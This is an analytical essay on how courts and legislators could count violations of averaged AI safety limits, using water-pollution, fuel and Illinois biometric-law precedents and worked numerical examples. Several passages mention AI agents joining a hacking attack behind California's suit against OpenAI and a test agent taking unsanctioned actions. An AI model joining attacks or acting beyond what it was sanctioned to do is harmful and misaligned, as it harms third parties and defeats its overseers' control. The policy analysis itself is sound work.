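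California's suit against OpenAI seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total therefore depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta has spoken of 80 known incidents. The maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted each incident once, but $2.5 billion if it counted each misled customer and there were a million of them. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, which would work like the separate recovery of gains under the American fuel rules.

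No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, so the meaning of "per violation" in that act remains untested. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

A company's promise can become stricter once a regulator turns it into an order. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, can seek civil penalties from a company that violates one of its final orders. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, each violation is a separate offence, and so is each day of continued disobedience. If an order set a quarterly limit on a failure rate, the government could argue that a company over the limit had disobeyed the order for the whole quarter. The company would reply, as Gwaltney did, that the average doesn't show a violation on any particular day. The order's drafters can avoid this dispute by specifying how many violations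 to count when a company exceeds the quarterly limit.

State officials can also bind a company by agreement. In 2025, California attorney general Rob Bonta obtained security commitments from OpenAI in a binding agreement over its restructuring, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The accord that several AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and carries no legal penalty, so there is no legal violation to count when a company breaks it. But a company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord could face the same kind of deception claim that Florida and California have brought.

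### The federal draft

Congress could change much of this, but it had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The main attempts to override state AI laws had been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission. None of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*).

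In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors every six months. A developer that failed to comply could owe up to $1 million "per violation per day", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

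The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It would leave generally applicable laws in place, so suits over deceptive promises could probably continue. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of November that the full text had not been released.

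If the final bill keeps the June draft's penalty of up to $1 million a day, whether federal or New York law is more protective will depend on how courts count the days of a breach. New York's maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million, so the federal maximum would be higher for a breach counted as lasting more than three days. If a developer missed a 90-day average, the federal maximum would be $1 million, below New York's, if courts counted a single violation, and $90 million if they counted every day.

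The draft's wording is very close to the Clean Water Act's "per day for each violation", which left courts disagreeing for decades about how to count breaches of averaged limits. For averaged fuel standards, Congress wrote a clause that specifies the count, and it could add a similar sentence to this bill before any developer is subject to a limit.

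## Applying the counting rules to an AI safety threshold

No one seems to have applied these counting rules to an AI safety threshold, so any answer has to rest on analogy. The nearest work is about setting the thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse limits on expected harm, so that outsiders can compare companies, audit them and eventually enforce the limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the counting problem, noting that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework under California's SB 53.

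Stelling and colleagues also found few limits precise enough to count breaches of. They assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". A numerical limit on how often a safeguard fails would fit what they call a key control indicator, a measurable sign of whether a safeguard works, but this section has to use an invented example.

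### One faulty release

Suppose a developer promises that its model will answer no more than 5% of restricted queries, meaning requests it is supposed to refuse, averaged over a 30-day month. One million such queries arrive, evenly spread over the month. A faulty release answers 25% of them for three days before the developer withdraws it. On the other 27 days the model answers 3%. Over the month it answers 52,000 queries, or 5.2%.

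The table applies a maximum of $1 million per violation, as in SB 53.

| What the court counts | Violations | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The breached average | 1 | $1 million |
| Days above 5% | 3 | $3 million |
| Days in the window | 30 | $30 million |
| Answers over the allowance | 2,000 | $2 billion |
| All answers to restricted queries | 52,000 | $52 billion |

The last figure can't be right, because the limit allowed 50,000 of those answers. The 2,000 excess answers correctly measure the size of the breach, but nobody can say which 2,000 they were, so calling each one a violation is artificial. It makes more sense to treat the excess as a quantity. At an illustrative rate of $500 per excess answer, an excess charge would be $1 million.

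In the water cases, a plant might take one sample a week, so it was rarely possible to count only the days with high readings. An AI developer can log every query with its date, which makes it possible to count only the three days above 5%. Strictly, a day above 5% does not by itself breach the monthly limit, just as a day above 10 did not for Plant B. But the logs show that the problem lasted three days, and a penalty for thirty days would not reflect that.

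Two developers with the same average can have very different months, as the next table shows.

| Month | Average | Days above 5% | Ceiling, single counting | Ceiling, every-day counting | Excess charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% for two days, then 3% | 4.5% | 2 | No breach | No breach | Nothing |
| 25% for three days, then 3% | 5.2% | 3 | $1 million | $30 million | $1 million |
| 5.2% every day | 5.2% | 30 | $1 million | $30 million | $1 million |
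| 25% every day | 25% | 30 | $1 million | $30 million | $100 million |

In the first row, the three-day fault produced 22,000 answers that the model would otherwise have refused, but averaging them with the model's good days left an excess of only 2,000. The developer would have complied if it had withdrawn the release within about 65 hours.

It could also have complied after three bad days if they came at the start of the month and it then held the rate to about 2.8%, instead of 3%, for the remaining 27 days. A developer can usually do this by making the model more cautious, but a more cautious model also refuses more harmless requests. A factory that treats its waste better affects its customers only through the price.

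In the last row, the developer never withdraws the faulty release. Once a breach is certain, extra days don't raise the ceiling under single or every-day counting. Counting days above 5% would add $1 million a day, and the excess charge would add about $3.7 million.

A pattern trigger would produce only a warning. The month is 4% over the limit, and a test like EPA's sets the bar for a large breach at 40%, so this would count as the first of the four small breaches needed for the trigger. The usual reason for leniency, that a well-run plant sometimes breaches its limit by chance, is much weaker here. If the developer grades all one million queries, chance moves the monthly rate by only about 0.02 percentage points, so a breach nearly always has a cause that someone could find.

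Six months is also a long time for a product that changes every few weeks. By the fourth breach, the developer may have replaced the model that caused the first. The four breaches would then be evidence about how the developer tests its releases rather than about any one model.

### Fingerprints and the danger of counting every use

Illinois has already faced the question of whether a law counts every use of a computer system as a separate violation. Its biometric privacy law requires companies to get informed consent before they collect a fingerprint or a face scan. A person can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

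The restaurant chain White Castle required an employee to scan her fingerprint whenever she used its computer system. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan created a new claim. The Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau's *2023 Case Report* (2023) summarises the decision and its dissent, which argued that a person loses control of her biometric data only once, when a company first takes it. White Castle had warned that damages for all the affected employees could exceed $17 billion. The court replied that the legislature should address excessive damages and asked it to clarify its intentions.

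The Illinois legislature did so in August 2024. Under *740 ILCS 14/20*, a company that repeatedly collects the same data from one person by the same method "has committed a single violation", and that person can recover at most once.

Chief Judge Brennan (2026), in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, applied the amendment to lawsuits already pending when it took effect. One plaintiff, a truck driver, alleged that a railroad had collected his fingerprint about 1,500 times. He could have claimed $7.5 million at $5,000 per scan, but a single recovery at that rate is $5,000.

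Brennan also read the 2023 decision more narrowly than the plaintiffs did. White Castle had argued that the employee sued too late, so in his view the Illinois court had decided only when a claim arises, not how many times she could recover. He added that damages under the law appear to be discretionary. If so, $17 billion was only the maximum, like the $6.66 million in Gwaltney's case, although the risk of owing that much can frighten a company into settling.

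His ruling is a federal court's prediction of what Illinois judges would decide. The law firm Thompson Coburn cautioned in its note on the case, *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*, that Illinois appellate courts had not yet addressed the question. Wood (2026) reported in *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* that experts still expected the ruling to lower settlements.

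When a product has millions of users, the total is still large even if penalties are counted per person instead of per scan. Two years after the amendment, Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, put the possible cost of one biometric class action at $32.5 billion. At $5,000 per person, that sum would require 6.5 million people.

The AI developer would have the same problem. If its 52,000 answers went to 20,000 users, counting one violation per user would still allow a penalty of up to $20 billion. Users are also the wrong people to count. Scanning someone's finger repeatedly wrongs that person, but a dangerous answer mainly threatens people other than the user, who may be the one intending harm.

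The comparison with biometric law also fails because every scan without consent was illegal, whereas the averaged limit permits most of the 52,000 answers.

### One fault, many failures

Illinois shows that a legislature can group repeated events into one violation. For AI, the natural group is all the failures that one fault causes. A defect in a treatment plant affects one outfall, but a defect in a model affects every user at once, so the number of failures depends on how many people are using it.

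Agents are AI systems that act on their own. If 700 of the 1,200 agents in a test joined an attack like the one behind California's suit against OpenAI, a court could count one violation for the whole attack, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or one for each participant, with a maximum of $700 million. Copies of one model that are given the same task are likely to make the same mistake, so 700 participants are not 700 independent signs of carelessness. The number of participants does make the attack more serious, and a judge can take that into account when setting the penalty.

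Even a small test can produce several counts. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 122 times and records 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the runs. The agent misbehaved in 8.2% of its runs but took 15.6 unsanctioned actions per 100 runs. It would comply with a limit of 10% of runs but breach a limit of 10 actions per 100 runs. Both measures are valid, but a promise to keep "the rate of unsanctioned actions below 10%" could mean either.

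Grouping by cause gives developers an incentive to define the cause broadly. Poor testing might explain every fault a company has in a year, and merging them all would leave it with one violation. Nygaard refused to let Powell Duffryn describe six years of violations as an upset, and developers should not be allowed to merge a year of faults this way either.

A time limit would help as well. The failures on the first day of the faulty release could count as one violation, no matter how many users received an answer. If the developer learned of the fault that evening and left the release in use for two more days, each additional day would count as a separate decision and a separate violation.

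### Traffic, versions and tests

Water permits usually limit an amount, but the AI limit applies to a rate, so the averaging method matters when traffic changes. Suppose the new release attracts attention and each of its three days brings twice as many restricted queries as a normal day. If the average is all answers divided by all queries, the monthly figure is 7%. If it is the mean of the thirty daily rates, it stays at 5.2%. If those three days instead bring half the normal traffic, the first method gives 4.2% and the developer complies, while the second still gives 5.2%.

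Dividing all answers by all queries is the better measure of harm because it gives each answer the same weight, but it also creates a way to cheat. The developer in the example could remove its breach by finding 40,000 more restricted queries that the model easily refuses, since 52,000 out of 1.04 million is exactly 5%. The public would still receive just as many dangerous answers. A factory could do the same by diluting its wastewater, which is one reason to limit the weight of a pollutant as well as its concentration, as Smithfield's permit did. An AI limit could likewise combine a maximum rate with a maximum number of answers.

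A maximum number would be much harder on large developers. At ten million queries a month, a rate of 5.2% means 20,000 excess answers, while a developer with 10,000 queries has 20 at the same rate. Under an excess charge, the large developer would owe $10 million and the small one $10,000. This difference seems right if each answer does about the same harm, although it gives the small developer little reason to improve.

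*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a related calculation for copyright violations. A modest failure rate on a test can lead to sizeable expected liability once the calculation includes how common such requests are, how often anyone enforces the law, how large the platform is and how severe each violation is. Severity alone varies by several orders of magnitude, so a flat rate of $500 per answer is crude.

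A factory also stays much the same over a month, but a model may change. If the limit applies to each version separately, the faulty release has an average of 25% and an excess of 20,000 answers, because the other version's good days no longer offset its failures. The charge rises from $1 million to $10 million.

If the 30-day limit applied to each version separately, a version in use for only three days would never complete a window, and a developer that replaced its model every four weeks could never breach the limit. The limit should therefore apply to the service across all versions, with a shorter limit, such as a daily maximum, to catch a bad release.

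A similar problem arises when a developer runs several models at once. If 90% of restricted queries go to a model that answers 3% of them and the rest go to one that answers 20%, the combined rate is 4.7%. The developer complies even though one of its models fails four times as often as the limit allows. The Acid Rain Program permits this kind of offsetting between boilers because a ton of sulphur dioxide does similar damage whichever boiler it comes from. This reasoning does not apply if the model that refuses less often is also more capable, since its answers could be more dangerous.

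The measured rate also depends on the choice of test. Suppose a model answers 1% of plainly worded restricted requests and 25% of cleverly disguised ones. Its rate is 3.4% on a test in which a tenth of the requests are disguised, and 5.8% on one in which a fifth are. A developer that chooses the mix can therefore lower its rate without changing the model, so an AI limit needs a rule on who may change the test and when. Stelling and colleagues compared developers' revised frameworks with earlier ones and found that some commitments appear to have weakened over time without clear justification.

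### How many answers to check

Grading a million queries takes an automated grader, which makes mistakes, or a great many people. Regulators and auditors will often check a random sample instead. For independent queries, the usual error in the measured rate is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the true rate and n is the number of queries in the sample. At a true rate of 4.5%, the standard error is 0.66 percentage points with 1,000 queries and 0.21 with 10,000. The table shows how often the rate measured in a sample would exceed 5%.

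| True rate | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5%, complying | 20% | Under 1% |
| 5.2%, as in the example | 58% | 81% |
| 6% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

If an auditor checked 1,000 queries a month, a complying developer would therefore appear to breach its limit about one month in five. Over a year, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false breach, and under every-day counting each one could bring a penalty of up to $30 million. The chance of four or more false breaches in a given six months would be only 1.7%, so a pattern trigger is far more useful when the regulator relies on small samples than when it has complete logs.

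Counting only the bad days also fails when samples are small. A sample of 1,000 a month is about 33 a day, and on a day when the model's true rate is 3%, there is a 26% chance that the sample rate will exceed 5%. In the example, about seven of the 27 good days would look bad, so the developer would seem to have had about ten days above 5% instead of three.

A regulator can allow for sampling error by requiring strong evidence of a breach. If it accepts a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a developer that is exactly at the limit, it needs a measured rate of about 6.3% from 1,000 queries, or 5.4% from 10,000. But a smaller sample raises the measured rate needed to show a breach, so a developer that controls the sampling would do as little of it as possible.

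The alternative is to make the developer prove that it complied. With the same 5% risk of error, it would need a measured rate of about 3.8% or less from 1,000 queries, or 4.6% or less from 10,000, so a developer that samples more can run closer to the limit. This is the better rule where the developer pays for the testing. However, it makes the limit stricter in practice, and whoever sets the 5% limit should take that into account.

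These figures assume that the queries in the sample are independent, but AI tests often ask the same question several times. If a sample of 1,000 consists of 100 questions asked ten times each, and the model always treats a given question the same way, the sample contains only 100 independent observations. The chance of a false breach at a true rate of 4.5% then rises from 20% to about 30%.

Larger samples don't correct a faulty grader. If the true rate is 4.5% and the grader mistakes 1% of refusals for answers, the measured rate is about 5.5% however many queries it checks. Allegheny Ludlum had a similar problem with its zinc readings and traced the error by sending parts of the same samples to two outside laboratories, as Becker described. A developer accused of a breach could have outside evaluators regrade the same responses. The regulator should be able to order regrading too, since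 a developer has no reason to question a grader that misses real failures.

### Failures that no average should excuse

In a month with a million queries, one answer changes the rate by 0.0001 percentage points. A developer at 3% would therefore remain well within its limit even if that answer gave someone decisive help with a biological weapon.

Averaging could hide the 700 agents just as easily. If the developer also ran a million agents that quarter without incident, only 0.07% of its agents would have joined the attack. Under a limit of 1% a quarter, the attack would go unpunished. No counting rule can solve this problem, because it comes from averaging itself.

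A daily maximum helps with failures that are merely frequent. If the developer had also promised not to exceed 10% on any day, the faulty release would have broken that limit on three known dates. If the developer had withdrawn the release after two days, the monthly average would have stayed within its limit, but the release would still have broken the daily limit twice.

Rare and very serious failures need a limit that doesn't use an average, because they are too uncommon for a rate to be of much use. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 attempts, a developer would need about 300,000 tests without a single failure. A regulator that wanted a reliable rate from real incidents would have to wait for disasters to happen.

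Each such event can count as one violation, but the penalty then depends entirely on the maximum per violation. If that maximum is $1 million, the worst failure a model could have would carry the same maximum penalty as a month at 5.2%. The maximum should be much higher for severe events, or should rise with the developer's turnover, as it does in Europe.

A regulator could also use harm to decide which failures belong in the average. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides each type of misuse into scenarios and separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm AI adds. With similar estimates, a regulator could average the answers that add little harm and prohibit outright those that could add a lot. The estimates would be rough, but sorting answers into two groups requires less precision than setting a penalty for each one.

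### What a drafter has to specify

The table lists the points a law or framework would have to settle, and the range of results in the example if it leaves them open.

| Point | Results if the wording is silent | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Window | 5.2% for the whole service, 25% for the faulty version | A calendar month, applied to the service through every change of version |
| Average | 5.2% or 7% if traffic doubles on the faulty days | All answers divided by all restricted queries |
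| Unit | 1 to 52,000 violations | Each day above 5% in a month that breaches the limit |
| Overlap | 28 to 840 violations with a rolling window | No day counts twice under the same limit |
| Common cause | 1 to 20,000 violations if the law counts users | Everything one fault causes in a day is one violation |
| Repetition | One breach or 28 with a rolling window | A new breach begins only after the rate has returned to compliance |
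| Severe events | No violation if the average passes | A separate limit with no averaging and a higher maximum |

The figures for rolling windows assume that the model runs at 3% before and after the fault. Every 30-day window that contains all three bad days then fails, and there are 28 such windows. Together they cover 57 different days, or 840 if each day counts once for every window that includes it. Under a trigger of four breaches, the developer would qualify as a repeat violator six days after a single fault began. Using calendar months avoids this repeated counting, though it could miss a fault split between two months.

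The hardest choice is the unit. Counting days above 5% caps the penalty at $3 million for the faulty release and $30 million for a model that runs at 5.2% all month, although both produced 2,000 excess answers. The second developer had a month to notice, which justifies some difference but perhaps not a tenfold one. An excess charge treats both developers alike. It could be combined with daily penalties, with the charge owed automatically and the penalties left to a judge's discretion.

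The threshold also needs a rule for who bears the burden of proof when records are poor. A presumption like the one in the American fuel rules would put it on the developer. The clause might read: "If the monthly rate exceeds 5%, each day of that month is a separate violation, except for any day on which the developer proves that the rate was 5% or lower." For the faulty release, a developer with full logs would face a penalty of $3 million, and one with none would face $30 million. A developer already handles every query on its own computers, so keeping the logs should cost it little, though privacy rules may limit how long it can hold them.

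If the developer has also promised a daily maximum of 10%, the drafter must decide whether each of the three faulty days counts as one violation or two. Kravitch's approach would give three violations in total, and Smith's would give six. Counting each day once seems fairer when a single fault breaks both limits on the same day, and a judge can still set a higher penalty for a day at 25% than for a day at 6%.

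Any higher maximum penalty for repeated breaches should apply only after the developer has had time to respond to the first breach. With automated logs, that could be only a few days. A developer's record of breaches should carry over from one model to the next, because otherwise each new model would start with a clean record.

The drafter might also reward developers that look for their own failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbours that can give a company a reduced penalty or immunity if it discovers a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. The safe harbours can exclude certain serious cases and bad faith. Such a discount makes sense for a fault that the required monthly test would have missed, but for a breach that the test was bound to reveal, it would reward the developer for doing what it already had to do.
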